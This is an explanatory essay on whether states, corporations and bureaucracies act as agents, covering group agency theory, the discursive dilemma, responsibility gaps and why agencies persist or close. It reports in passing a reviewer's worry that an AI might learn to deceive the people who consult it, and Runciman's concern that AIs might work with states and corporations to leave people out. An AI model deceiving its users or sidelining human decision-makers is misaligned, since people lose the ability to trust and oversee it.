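The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* builds on Shalizi's claim that the singularity began with the Industrial Revolution, and offers more of a mechanism. It describes prices, official statistics and bureaucratic categories as "coarse-grainings", summaries that leave out most of the detail. A manufacturer who knows the price of copper doesn't have to know what is happening in every mine. These summaries let millions of strangers coordinate, and the new ways of organizing people made new technologies of production possible. This explains part of the growth without treating any institution as an agent. The essay denies that markets and bureaucracies have intentions, though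 it notes that people have regularly talked as if they did.

### Benefits, dangers and the alliance with AI

Stross mostly describes the damage that companies do. Runciman told Lewis that "we are very lucky" to live with states and corporations, because impersonal rule is less corrupt and dangerous than personal rule. He also thinks they could kill us all. A president can start a war by pressing the nuclear button only because an elaborate organization is ready to carry out the order.

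Eagleton objects to the claim that "we" handed over control, since "we" can hardly include the Indians who died as a result of British colonialism. He thinks the state served a particular class, so the title should describe "a smash-and-grab" rather than a handover. Runciman does list colonial exploitation among the horrors that states and corporations have caused, but Eagleton is right that its victims didn't hand over anything willingly.

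Counting states as artificial agents also means that one kind of artificial agent can restrain another. Hobbes saw corporations as a threat to the state and compared them to "worms in the entrails of a natural man", a line that Engelsberg Ideas' *Leviathan 2.0* (2023) quotes. Runciman believes that the state is still stronger because it has an army and a currency, which even the largest companies lack. He said that the US Treasury stopped Mark Zuckerberg's planned currency, Libra. Runciman therefore expects states and corporations to compete for control of AI, which their own power and money made possible.

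Runciman worries more that AIs will cooperate with states and corporations. At the end of his introduction, he suggests that AIs may resemble states and corporations more than any of them resembles a human being, and asks what would happen if they worked together and left people out. States and corporations have never fully escaped their human make-up, but AI might allow them to.

Having a lot in common is a poor reason to expect cooperation, since rival airlines have a lot in common and still compete. Runciman gave Lewis a better argument, about war. In a game of chicken, the side that can't back down has the advantage. A state can gain this advantage by giving the decision to fire to a machine that won't hesitate, and by making sure that its enemy knows. Runciman thinks this is one reason why China is investing so heavily in AI weapons. This can happen without machines conspiring with each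 other, because each state has a reason to remove people from the decision before its rival does.

Donoghue thinks the comparison with AI fails because states and corporations can't exist without people, while AI increasingly can. The *New Yorker* review adds that we can appeal to the people who run states, but an AI that is indifferent to us would ignore our appeals. Both points count against treating a ministry as though it were already an AI. They also make Runciman's worry more serious, because if institutions are open to appeal only because people staff them, replacing those people with AI could end that openness.

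*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) uses a different test for what counts as an artificial man. People made Hobbes's Leviathan by art, but something "grown rather than designed" is a creature and not an artificial man. That phrase fairly describes modern AI systems, whose abilities come from training and not from a written plan. But nobody designed Britain, so by the same standard it isn't an artificial man either.

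One of Runciman's few prescriptions is to let AI systems give us answers but not make our decisions. The *New Yorker* reviewer replied that the two are hard to separate, and that an AI might learn to deceive the people who consult it. AI agents have since made the separation harder, because someone who gives an agent a goal leaves it to decide most of the steps.

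## Can an organization have goals that none of its members has?

Hobbes gave his artificial man no intelligence of its own, and Runciman follows him in this. Several philosophers go further and hold that some organizations are group agents, meaning groups organized so that they form and act on their own beliefs and goals. On their view, "the company wants to expand" can be literally true even if nobody in the company wants it to.

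### From individual acts to corporate ones

The American philosopher Peter French argued in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) that a corporation can act intentionally because it has an internal decision structure. This structure consists of a chart of who may decide what and rules, usually found in company policy, for recognizing when a decision is the corporation's. Under this structure, directors' votes become one act of the corporation when they are cast at a properly called meeting for a motion that fits the policy, whereas an informal show of hands elsewhere would commit nobody.

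A corporation's reasons can also differ from those of the people who voted. Suppose one director of Aldous Lamps voted for bicycle lights in 1985 to save her salary, and another voted for them to annoy a rival. The case made in the paper in front of them was that bicycle lights would replace lost sales. On French's account, replacing lost sales is the company's reason, regardless of why the directors voted as they did.

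A sceptic can accept nearly all of this and still argue that, because people wrote the policies and the paper, the company's reason may just be one that some manager once had. A stronger case would be a company acting on a view that nobody in it has ever held. Christian List and Philip Pettit, the best-known defenders of group agency, showed how that can happen.

### What an agent needs

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, sets three conditions for being an agent:

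1. It has states that represent how things are, which work as its beliefs.
2. It has states that motivate it, which work as its desires or goals.
3. It can act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs.

A person who thinks there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it meets all three conditions. List thinks many animals and some robots meet them too, since the conditions don't mention feelings. In a company, an approved sales forecast could work as a belief and a budget target as a goal, but only if they guide what the staff do.

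A company also needs reasonably consistent beliefs to act on them. A board's collective beliefs can be inconsistent even when each member's are perfectly consistent.

### The discursive dilemma

Suppose that the two sisters and the works manager were the three directors of Aldous Lamps in 1985. They agreed that the company should switch to bicycle lights if, and only if, the paraffin orders had gone for good and the workshop could make bicycle lights at a profit.

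| | Have the paraffin orders gone for good? | Could we make bicycle lights at a profit? | Should we switch? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elder sister | yes | no | no |
| Younger sister | no | yes | no |
| Works manager | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Although each director's answers are consistent, the majority's answers contradict one another. If the board voted on all three questions, its minutes would record that the old orders had gone and that bicycle lights would be profitable, but also that the company should not switch.

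The board could avoid the contradiction by voting on fewer questions. If it voted only on the last one, the company would go on making paraffin lamps. If it voted on the first two and drew the conclusion from the results, the company would switch, although two of its three directors thought it shouldn't.

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) repeats one of their examples, in which a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Two of the three judges find that there was a contract and two find a breach, but only one finds both. The defendant loses if the court counts the votes on each question separately, but wins if it counts the judges' votes on liability. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma, because it can arise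 in any group that reasons together about connected questions.

Their other main example is more extreme. The employees of a company they own are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a guard against electrocution. They should do so if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss. Of three employees, one doubts that the guard would work, one doubts the danger and one can't bear the loss, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise has a majority of two to one, so the group will give up the pay rise if it decides by voting on the premises.

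The dilemma needn't be very rare. With three directors and two premises, there are 64 possible combinations of views, and six of them produce it. If the directors formed their views by tossing coins, it would arise about 9% of the time. Directors who read the same reports will probably agree more often than they would by chance, which should make it less common.

### The impossibility result

A cleverer voting rule won't remove the problem. List and Pettit considered groups of two or more people who have to judge at least two separate claims, and also whether both are true. They proved that no rule for turning the members' judgments into the group's can meet all of these conditions:

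- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of members' views, as long as each member's own views are rational.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who holds which view.
- Systematicity: the rule treats all claims alike, so two claims with the same supporters get the same verdict.
- Collective rationality: the group accepts either each claim or its negation, never accepts both, and accepts whatever follows from the claims it has accepted.

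The board's table contains most of the proof. Two directors accept that the orders have gone, two accept that bicycle lights would pay, and two accept that these claims are not both true. Anonymity and systematicity together require the group to treat claims with equal numbers of supporters alike, so it has to accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it has not accepted that the first two claims are not both true, so it must accept that both are true. It must then accept that the orders have gone, which contradicts its accepting none of the three.

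The same proof works for any larger odd number of members if we add members in pairs, one who accepts both claims and one who rejects both. With an even number, a tie is enough to prove the result, because if half the members accept a claim and half accept its negation, the rule must make the group accept both or neither.

Given the votes in the table, any complete and consistent position will include at least one view that most of the directors reject, whatever procedure the board uses. If the board accepts both premises, it has to switch, which two directors oppose. Otherwise it has to reject at least one premise, and two directors accept each of them.

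Groups do manage to make decisions, and List and Pettit describe four workable ways out, each of which gives up one of the conditions:

- The members' views can converge. If the members line up on a single scale, so that the supporters of every claim are at one end and its opponents at the other, majority voting gives the group the views of the member in the middle.
- The group can give one person the authority to decide.
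- It can settle some questions first and derive the others from them, as the board does when it votes only on the premises.
- It can demand a very large majority and leave many questions open. For three linked questions, any threshold above two-thirds is safe, but on a board of three that means unanimity.

List and Pettit think many corporate bodies implicitly rely on authority. Directors keep the company's position coherent, and shareholders can revolt if the directors do this badly. This limits what we can learn about actual companies from the theorem. If a chief executive settles every question, the company's views are the chief executive's. If the directors can be ordered along a scale, the company's views are the middle director's. Under the large-majority rule, at least one member agrees with everything the group has accepted. Of the four methods, in their pure forms, only the third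 can leave a group with a conclusion that no member believes. Whether a company has views of its own therefore depends on how it makes decisions, which most outsiders never see.

### From judgments to goals

The theorem is about judgments, and a goal is more than a judgment. By voting on the premises, the employees reach a group decision that none of them favours. That decision starts to work as a goal when it guides what happens next, such as when somebody orders the guard, somebody else follows up with the supplier, and the next budget is based on lower pay.

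Earlier decisions can guide later ones in the same way. In another of List and Pettit's examples, a political party announces in January that it will cut taxes and in June that it will spend more on defence. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending. The members can't simply vote for what they now prefer, because the party has to either keep to its earlier announcements or revise them. If some members have left since then, the party may be committed to a combination of policies that no current member would have chosen. Companies probably acquire goals that none of their members has more often in this way than through a three-way split on a board, because their staff and directors come and go for decades.

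List notes that, despite the theorem, the members' attitudes and the group's procedure together still determine the group's attitudes. But the group's view on a question generally isn't determined by the members' views on that question alone, because it can also depend on their views on other questions. In the employees' case, all three could oppose giving up the pay rise and the group could still decide to give it up.

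None of this gives the group interests, feelings or a drive to survive. The procedure that gives a group its own view can end the group as easily as preserve it. Suppose the directors of Aldous Lamps agree to close the company if it can't pay its debts and has no buyer. If their votes split as they did over bicycle lights, a board that decides by premises will close the company against the wishes of two of its three directors.

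List also doubts that groups have subjective experiences. He relies on neuroscientific theories that link consciousness to very dense internal feedback, which occurs in mammalian brains but not in corporations. Rich (2016), in *The Moral Agency of Corporations and its Implications for Criminal Law Theory*, argues instead that corporations are emotional entities. That claim would need separate evidence, because a theorem about yes-or-no judgments implies nothing about feelings.

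### Is talk of corporate goals just shorthand?

List argues that we often can't explain what organizations do without treating them as agents. Economists model firms as rational decision-makers, and scholars of international relations did the same with the United States and the Soviet Union. We believe in gravity because physics can't do without it, and List thinks the same reasoning gives us a provisional reason to believe in group agents. This is his reply to the obvious objection that "Microsoft intends to increase its profits" is a short way of saying that its managers, directors or shareholders intend this. The argument doesn't cover every group, since we learn nothing by treating the pedestrians in a street as an agent, and List thinks that workers on strike are still individuals acting together.

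The models are weaker evidence than he suggests. Economists often assume that firms maximize profit, for instance, but a firm can survive for decades without doing so. We also don't need a group agent to explain the small board's switch to bicycle lights, because the three directors' votes and the rule for counting them fully explain it.

But explaining the switch by the votes alone misses a pattern. If the two sisters had held each other's opinions, the company would still have switched, because it would still have accepted both premises. An explanation in terms of the company's position covers both cases, and many others in which different people cast the votes. This advantage grows with the size of the organization, because it becomes harder to find out what everyone thinks. A large organization is also less likely to have one coherent position, however. For example, the sales department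 may promise something that the engineers have ruled out. The discursive dilemma therefore makes a better case for group agency in a board or a court than in a company with fifty thousand employees.

Ludwig (2017), in *From plural to institutional agency*, gives the shorthand view a precise form. Ludwig analyses the statement that the US Supreme Court ruled in 1896 that segregation was constitutional as meaning that there was such a ruling, and that every member of the Court at the time, and nobody else, was an agent of it. This analysis does not count the Court itself as a further agent. The justices were members because enough people accepted the rules that made them members.

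Ludwig's example is awkward because Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented from the ruling and Justice David Brewer took no part in the case. He could say that Harlan helped make the ruling by voting under rules that let the majority prevail, but it is harder to see how Brewer helped.

In *From Plural to Institutional Agency*, a review of the book, the philosopher Michael Bratman finds a similar problem with companies. Ludwig takes a corporation's members to be its shareholders, so a manager who owns no shares isn't among the agents when the company acts. Bratman also considers a judge who works only for the pay and doesn't care whether the legal system functions. On Ludwig's account, this judge doesn't count as a member of the state. Ludwig doubts that there are such officials, because people in government have accepted their roles. Bratman proposes counting them as members if they are responding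 to incentives or authority that other people set up to make the institution work.

This would repair Ludwig's theory without adding a group agent. Bratman's more basic objection is that explaining an institution's actions through its members doesn't show that the institution isn't an agent. We can explain a person's action through the person's psychological states and still say that the person acted.

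Ludwig also denies that institutions are agents on the ground that an agent needs a large web of connected attitudes. A committee's mind, he writes, "can really be quite empty except for a handful of thoughts". List and Pettit accept the requirement but think some groups meet it, because dealing with discursive dilemmas makes those groups keep their judgments connected. Bratman wonders whether a group needs as full a web as a person does. If it doesn't, much of the dispute is about how many connected attitudes are enough, and a company with thousands of policies, forecasts and contracts has a better claim to being an agent than a committee that meets twice a year.

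More recently, *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel 2026) challenges List and Pettit's theory by contrasting it with Michael Tomasello's work on how human cooperation evolved.

### Does a moral agent have to be aware of its goals?

In *How Autonomy Alone Debunks Corporate Moral Agency* (2013), David Rönnegard argues that a corporation can't be morally responsible separately from its members. He thinks a moral agent must be able to choose which of its desires to act on, so it must be aware of them. Someone who wants to eat meat may also want not to act on that desire, out of concern for animals. A donkey can choose between hay and sugar, but it can't reflect on its desires in this way. Rönnegard quotes Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote in a 2010 dissent that corporations have no beliefs or desires.

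Rönnegard also rejects the argument that a corporation must have intentions because we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it does. We could predict a spring's behaviour that way too. When a corporation does wrong, he looks for the person who made the choice. If shareholders ask a manager to increase profits and the manager decides to steal a competitor's secrets, the manager is responsible for the theft.

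List agrees with some of this. He doesn't think corporations are conscious, and he treats successful prediction only as evidence of agency. But he thinks moral agency requires the ability to make moral judgments and act on them, and doesn't require awareness. He takes the compliance departments and ethics committees in many organizations as signs of this ability. They are weak signs, since Enron had a 64-page code of ethics when it collapsed in 2001.

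Rönnegard's argument is weaker against the claim that companies have goals, because his donkey has goals and chooses between them without being morally responsible for anything. He could reply that a donkey feels its desires, but he would then need a separate argument, beyond the one about autonomy, that having a goal requires feeling it.

Rönnegard (2024) proposes in *Corporate Accountability. Not Moral Responsibility* that legislators set standards for corporations and hold them legally accountable. A court can fine a company without deciding whether it has a mind. By contrast, List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that the moral agency of groups supports holding corporations liable in civil and even criminal law.

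### Group agents as a kind of AI

In his 2021 paper, List suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence whose "hardware" is social rather than electronic. He borrows from Rohit Parikh, who used the term "social software" for procedures and institutions that work like computer programs running on people. On this view, agency can run on biological, electronic or social hardware.

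This resembles Stross's slow AI, but List doesn't claim that group agents maximize anything, and his examples include universities and churches. He is mainly interested in who is responsible when an artificial agent does harm. Almost two hundred people died when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. List calls this a responsibility gap. He expects similar gaps with self-driving cars and military drones, which may cause harm even when their makers and operators have been careful.

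List uses the example of a hurricane to show that a responsibility gap doesn't prove there is another agent to blame. To be responsible for a choice, an agent must be able to judge right and wrong, have the relevant information and control what it does. He sees no reason in principle why a company or an AI system couldn't meet these conditions. He would give either one legal rights only where this benefits people or other beings that matter in themselves.

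List also identifies an important difference, which is that people make up a group agent but usually only design and operate an AI system. A group can't act unless some of its members do, while an AI system may run with little or no human input. This is why the impossibility theorem matters for groups and not for AI. Because a company's attitudes depend on its members' attitudes, we need an argument that they aren't simply the same, whereas nobody would assume that an AI system's attitudes must be those of its programmers.

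List wants regulators to allow powerful organizations to operate in high-stakes settings only if their structure makes them fit to be held responsible. An AI system would have to meet the same standard or have legal representatives who take full responsibility for it. He hopes such systems will be "conversable", Pettit's term for agents whose actions we can challenge with moral reasons. Today's language models can already discuss moral reasons fluently but, as with Enron's code of ethics, it is harder to tell whether the stated reasons control behavior.

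A published reply to List, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, objects that requiring moral AI is too demanding, because it is technically difficult and a system's quality can be checked in other ways. It adds that transferring liability can plausibly fill a responsibility gap only where there is already an independent case for holding the group responsible. Both objections are to List's regulations, not to his comparison. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, whom List cites as opponents, also consider robots and groups together but conclude that neither can be morally responsible.

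Organizations that include both people and AI systems blur List's distinction between the two kinds of agent. The programme for the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's 2025 workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* included a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether such a mixed group could be blameworthy. A mixed group's attitudes would no longer depend only on human attitudes. The impossibility theorem would still apply, because List and Pettit assume only that the members' judgments are rational. Three AI directors could split over bicycle lights as the sisters and their works manager did.

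## Why do bureaucracies outlive their purposes?

In the 1920s the US government began storing helium for airships. The navy flew its last airship in 1962, but Congress didn't vote to sell the reserve until the 1990s, and the sale wasn't completed until 2024. By then rockets, laboratories and hospital scanners needed helium, so the reserve was still useful, though no longer for airships.

In a discursive dilemma, a group can acquire a goal that none of its members holds. A more familiar complaint is that an organization carries on after losing its original goal, as the helium reserve did. Sociologists call it goal displacement when an organization's upkeep or procedures replace its founders' purpose. They have proposed several explanations, which differ mainly in whose motives they depend on and what those motives are.

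### Officials whom nobody can replace

*Oligarchy*, a set of extracts from Robert Michels's *Political Parties* (1911), explains how the German Social Democratic Party, which was committed to equality and revolution, came to have permanent rulers. Michels was a sociologist and a former member of the party, which had about a million members. Ten thousand people can't debate in one hall, so they choose delegates. At first the delegates keep their ordinary jobs and follow instructions. As the party grows, the work starts to require full-time staff who know law, taxation and parliamentary procedure. The party pays these people and later trains them. Of 141 students Michels counted at the party's school in Berlin, 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 found jobs in it after the course, and 40 had to go back to manual work.

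Michels summed up his "iron law of oligarchy" in the words "Who says organization, says oligarchy." Members find it hard to dismiss leaders they can't do without. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned because ordinary party members disagreed with them about a general strike, and voters re-elected all but three of them.

This explains who runs the party. The officials' own stake in the party helps explain why it would give up on revolution. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) points out that party posts gave former workers social mobility and relative affluence, which they would have lost if a failed uprising had led the state to ban the party. The encyclopedia article *Michels, Robert* lists goal displacement as one of ten things Michels meant by "oligarchy". The party's survival came to matter more than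 the revolution, and its officials spent their time on wage bargaining and local government. They didn't need bad motives to do this, because the party really would have struggled without its officials.

The mechanism works only if officials want to keep their posts and members are happy to leave the work to them. It is probably strongest in working-class organizations, where a leader who loses office may have to return to the factory, whereas a lawyer who loses a seat in parliament can return to practicing law. Competition between parties also limits it, since leaders who ignore their voters may lose them to a rival. Some of what Michels regarded as decline may have been what the members wanted, because better wages were worth having even without a revolution.

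### Rules that become ends

The American sociologist Robert Merton looked for the problem among ordinary clerks. In "Bureaucratic Structure and Personality" (1940), he argued that an office needs its staff to be reliable, so it rewards them for keeping to the rules. Over time they come to value the rules for their own sake, and apply them even when doing so defeats the rules' purpose.

One of Merton's examples is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole in 1929. US officials refused him citizenship because the rule required five years of unbroken residence, and he had been away in Antarctica on an American expedition. An official who made an exception to the rule would have had to defend that decision.

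Merton's mechanism requires only that each official prefer decisions nobody can blame them for. Aldous Lamps's 1979 rule about late payers could have lasted for the same reason, since no bookkeeper ever got into trouble for applying it. But rigid rules don't keep an organization running, and they may well put a company out of business. Merton explains how officials can lose sight of their organization's purpose, provided that something else keeps it funded.

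### Support at a price

In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), Philip Selznick described an organization that gave up some of its aims to protect the rest. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933 to build dams, sell electricity and improve farming in a poor part of the South. Private power companies opposed it and it needed local support, so it ran its farm programme through the region's agricultural colleges and their advisers. Harcourt Morgan, the director responsible for agriculture, came from the University of Tennessee, where he had been president and dean of agriculture (*Crisis Behind The TVA*, Invention & Technology).

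Selznick called this co-optation, meaning bringing outsiders into an organization's decision-making to head off a threat. The colleges' allies were mainly the better-off farmers. Under their influence, the Authority opposed other federal agencies that were trying to help poor tenants and conserve soil. It also abandoned a plan to keep a broad strip of public land around its reservoirs. In return, it gained local defenders for its electricity business.

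In this case the leaders did act to preserve the organization, and the outsiders wanted to use it for their own ends. But the directors may have cared about its survival mostly because they cared about the dams. We also can't be sure that the bargain saved the Authority, because electricity customers could defend it as well as farmers. *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis from SUNY Press, puts more weight on "ruthless domination" and on conflicts within the New Deal (the Roosevelt government's programme against the Depression).

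### Do officials want bigger budgets?

Economists tried to explain bureaucracy by the self-interest of the people in it. In *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), Anthony Downs assumed that some officials want promotion, some want a quiet life and others are devoted to a policy. In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), William Niskanen assumed instead that officials all seek the largest possible budget, because pay, power, reputation and perks tend to rise with it.

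His theory depends on a bargain between an agency and whoever funds it. Suppose a city council values the first food inspection of the month at £100 and each further one at £1 less than the one before. Each inspection costs £60. The council should buy about 40, because after that an inspection is worth less than it costs. But only the inspectorate knows the cost, and it offers 80 inspections for £4,800 or none at all. Eighty inspections are worth about £4,800 to the council in total, so it loses nothing by accepting.

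In general, suppose *Q* inspections have a total value of *aQ* − ½*bQ*² and cost *cQ*. The council does best when the value of the last inspection equals its cost, at *Q* = (*a* − *c*)/*b*. The agency expands until total value equals total cost, at *Q* = 2(*a* − *c*)/*b*. The agency is therefore twice the size it should be, as long as the last inspection still has some value.

This result depends on the council being very passive. A real council could demand a price for 40 inspections, send in an auditor, or ask a neighboring city what it pays.

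Patrick Dunleavy disputed the assumption about motives instead. In *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991), he separated the money an agency spends on itself from the money that only passes through it. If a pensions ministry's budget doubles, nearly all of the increase goes to pensioners, and its top official gets more work for the same salary. Dunleavy thought senior officials would rather have a small office close to power, do interesting policy work, and hand the routine work to others. From 1988 the British government moved most of its civil servants into separate executive agencies without much resistance from the top, which fits his theory better than Niskanen's.

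The political scientist James Q. Wilson doubted that agencies consistently maximize anything. According to davekasten's review of Wilson's book on bureaucracy, Wilson saw agencies as muddled in the same way people are, only on a larger scale, and thought their daily tasks often had no clear connection to their official goals.

Even if officials want more money, they have no special reason to prefer an obsolete task to a useful one. They also need outside support. In a passage quoted in *Does organizational adaptation really matter?* (Boin, Kofman and colleagues, 2016), Downs says that a bureau can survive only while it can show that its services are worthwhile to some group with enough influence to keep it alive.

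### People who need it to stay open

*Permanently Failing Organizations* (1989), by the sociologists Marshall Meyer and Lynne Zucker, argues that an organization can perform poorly for years without closing because people other than its owners depend on it. The owners usually want it to perform well and would close it if it didn't, but its workers, suppliers and neighbours may mainly want it to stay open. These aims don't conflict while the organization does well. When performance falls, the owners lose interest just as the others start to fight to keep it open.

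*Permanently Failing Organizations* discusses the Rath meatpacking company in Waterloo, Iowa, whose workers took control in 1980 to save their jobs. The plant closed in 1985, so "permanently" is an exaggeration, but the workers kept it open longer than investors seeking a return would have.

Of these mechanisms, this one best explains how an organization can outlive its purpose, because the people keeping it open don't have to care about its purpose or even about the organization itself. They would presumably have accepted the same wages from another employer.

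Government agencies have dependants too. *Policy Networks and the US Congressional Efforts to Terminate Four* (2012) compares four agencies that Congress tried to eliminate in the 1980s and 1990s. Congress eliminated three, including the Interstate Commerce Commission, which had regulated railways since 1887. The National Endowment for the Arts survived, which the article attributes to its active network of supporters. With only four cases, it is hard to rule out other explanations, such as the Endowment's low cost.

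### What the polio charity did after the vaccine

Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio. It asked the public to send dimes to the White House, and the comedian Eddie Cantor named the appeal the March of Dimes. According to the March of Dimes' own history, the foundation paid for vaccine research for seventeen years while its volunteers helped people who had caught the disease. It funded the development of Jonas Salk's vaccine, which researchers tested on more than 1.8 million children, according to National Geographic. On 12 April 1955, the researchers announced that the vaccine was safe and effective.

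People still needed vaccinating and those already paralysed needed care, but the end was in sight. On the same day, reporters asked the foundation's president, Basil O'Connor, what it would do next. In an oral history published by Columbia University, the health campaigner Mary Lasker recalled him answering that mental health was the greatest single problem facing Americans and that the foundation was considering it. In 1958 he announced that it would take up birth defects and arthritis instead. The foundation later concentrated on birth defects, officially became the March of Dimes in 1979, and has campaigned against premature birth since 2003.

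The sociologist David Sills studied the foundation's volunteers in *The Volunteers* (1957), while O'Connor was still deciding. Engage's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* describes the problem as what happens to volunteers' energy and devotion once they have done the job. Sills expected the foundation to find a new cause, partly because many volunteers already saw it as more than a polio charity. He wrote of a "succession of goals", in which an organization achieves one aim and adopts another. This differs from goal displacement, in which people stop pursuing the original aim before achieving it.

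The choice of a new cause looks like self-preservation because O'Connor started with an organization and considered at least three causes for it, rather than starting with birth defects and looking for the best way to prevent them. The decision to keep the organization came before the choice of its purpose, as we would expect if people were acting to make it last.

But Lasker's role supports a different explanation. She didn't work for the foundation or depend on its survival, yet she urged O'Connor to take up mental health because she thought highly of him as a leader and wanted to reuse what he had built. The foundation had thousands of trained fundraisers, a well-known name, and experience of funding medical research, which would have been expensive to rebuild. Its donors could also judge the new cause for themselves, since they were free to stop giving.

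Both motives probably played a part, since they led to the same decision. They would have led to different decisions only if the new cause had been a bad fit for the organization, as happened with the Townsend movement. It campaigned for generous old-age pensions in the 1930s and lost most of its appeal once the government was paying pensions through Social Security. Its clubs survived for years by organizing social evenings and selling vitamins, which nobody would have founded a pensions movement to do.

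### How often do government agencies close?

We can't learn from case studies how common this is. Herbert Kaufman tried to find out in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) by listing the agencies in US executive departments in 1923 and checking which were still there in 1973. Most were. Reason's *Are Government Organization Immortal?; Bureaucracy*, a review of the book, took his answer to be yes.

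*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) followed agencies from their creation and came to the opposite conclusion. Two later studies took a similar approach. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) followed the agencies of Roosevelt's first term, and the 2016 study by Boin, Kofman and colleagues followed agencies outside the main departments.

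| Study | US federal agencies in the sample | How many had ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kaufman, 1976 | 175 that existed in 1923 | 27 by 1973 (15%) |
| Lewis, 2002 | 426 created between 1946 and 1997 | 251 by the end of 1997 (59%) |
| Boin and colleagues, 2010 | 63 created between 1933 and 1936 | 47 by 2007 (75%) |
| Boin and colleagues, 2016 | 142 independent agencies, 1933–2011 | 74 by the end of 2011 (52%) |

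Lewis's article prints his share as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

The percentages understate the gap between Kaufman and Lewis, because Kaufman's agencies had fifty years in which to close and most of Lewis's had far fewer. A fairer comparison uses the hazard rate, which is the chance that an existing organization will end within the next year. The average works out to about 0.3% from Kaufman's data. Lewis recorded 251 closures in 6,550 agency-years, a rate of about 3.8%, which is more than ten times as high.

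Much of the difference comes from agencies that opened and closed between Kaufman's two lists. An agency that lasted from 1933 to 1943, for example, was on neither. More than half of the New Deal agencies lasted no longer than twelve years. The agencies he did track had already survived until 1923, so many were past the early years, when closure is more likely. They were also inside the main departments, where agencies may last longer than elsewhere. Kaufman admitted that his selection was biased toward continuity.

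Lewis's definition of termination raised his figure. He counted an agency as terminated if it had changed its name, location and functions, even when its staff and some of its work continued elsewhere. Some agencies have been abolished while their purposes continued. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to do the remaining work. In *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2004), Lewis gives the example of the US Information Agency, whose functions the State Department absorbed in 1999.

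### What agencies die of

Politics was one of the main reasons agencies ended in Lewis's data. An agency's hazard rate, its risk of ending at a given time, was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when it was created. The rate was also about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress, because a threatened agency then had fewer defenders in power. Agencies created by law were about half as likely to end as those created by executive order. These results fit the idea that agencies survive as long as someone powerful wants them.

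Democrats created the New Deal agencies, and a Democratic president and Congress abolished 83% of those that ended. The eight agencies that Boin and colleagues classify as relief organizations lasted eight years on average, compared with 31 for the rest. Relief for the unemployed was no longer urgent once the war brought jobs, so governments do seem to sometimes close an agency because it is no longer needed.

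Downs believed that a bureau becomes less likely to be closed as it gets older. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found instead that the risk of closure peaks about five years after an agency is created. They suggest that politicians need time to learn whether an agency is any good. They also found that closures were less likely when the government was short of money, since closing an agency has costs of its own.

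The 2016 study by Boin and colleagues tested whether agencies can save themselves by finding a new mission, as the polio charity did. Overall, changing the mission made no clear difference. But agencies that rewrote their mission statement in the year before Congress passed a law about them were about seven times as likely to end. Agencies that adapted after the law passed did much better. The agencies that changed early may have done so because they were already in trouble, so this doesn't prove that changing the mission is dangerous. The results are still evidence against the idea that bureaucracies keep themselves alive by inventing new work.

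Most of this research is American. Glor (2013) reviewed 33 published studies of how often organizations end, expecting private firms to have the highest rates. Instead, the US federal government had the highest average rate, with private firms second. The US may therefore be a poor guide to other countries, but other governments also close agencies. In 2010 the British government reviewed 901 public bodies and announced that it would abolish 192.

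### The closures of 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 with Republican majorities in both houses of Congress. In Lewis's results, this is the most dangerous situation for an agency that Democrats created. One such agency was the US Agency for International Development, which John F. Kennedy had set up by executive order in 1961. It had about ten thousand staff. The administration cancelled more than 80% of its programmes, and the State Department took over the remainder on 1 July 2025, less than six months after Trump's return.

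The Department of Education fared better, as Lewis's findings about agencies created by law would suggest. Congress established it in 1979, and only Congress can abolish it. At the end of 2025 it still existed, but it had lost about half of its staff and was handing programmes to other departments. A researcher who counted only legal existence would record it as a survivor and miss these losses.

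The Department of Government Efficiency, which led the cuts, was a temporary organization due to end in July 2026. But in November 2025 the head of the government's personnel office said that it no longer existed as a centralized body.

Lewis had already undermined the claim that agencies are immortal, and these cases are enough to refute it. But they don't show that agencies close once they have served their purpose, because the people and countries that had relied on American aid still needed it.

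### Beyond any member's intent?

Bureaucracies often perpetuate themselves without any member intending it. The officials who turned Balchen down were not trying to make the citizenship rules absurd, and the German party's first paid secretaries did not set out to tame a revolution. This doesn't show that the bureaucracy itself intended the result. Most of these mechanisms depend on what individuals want for themselves, such as a salary or a quiet life. Where people did aim at the organization's survival, as at the Tennessee Valley Authority, they were the ones in charge.

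New officials in Michels's party would probably soon behave like the old ones, for the same private reasons. So although a defender of group agents could reply, as with the board that switched to bicycle lights, that the pattern would survive a change of people, this isn't evidence of a separate will.

Better evidence would be an organization that fought to survive when nobody in or around it had anything to gain. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which Congress created in 1967 to fund public radio and television, came close to a test of this. Congress took back its funding in July 2025, and most of the staff left. The directors could have kept it as an empty shell at very little cost, but in January 2026 they voted to dissolve it.

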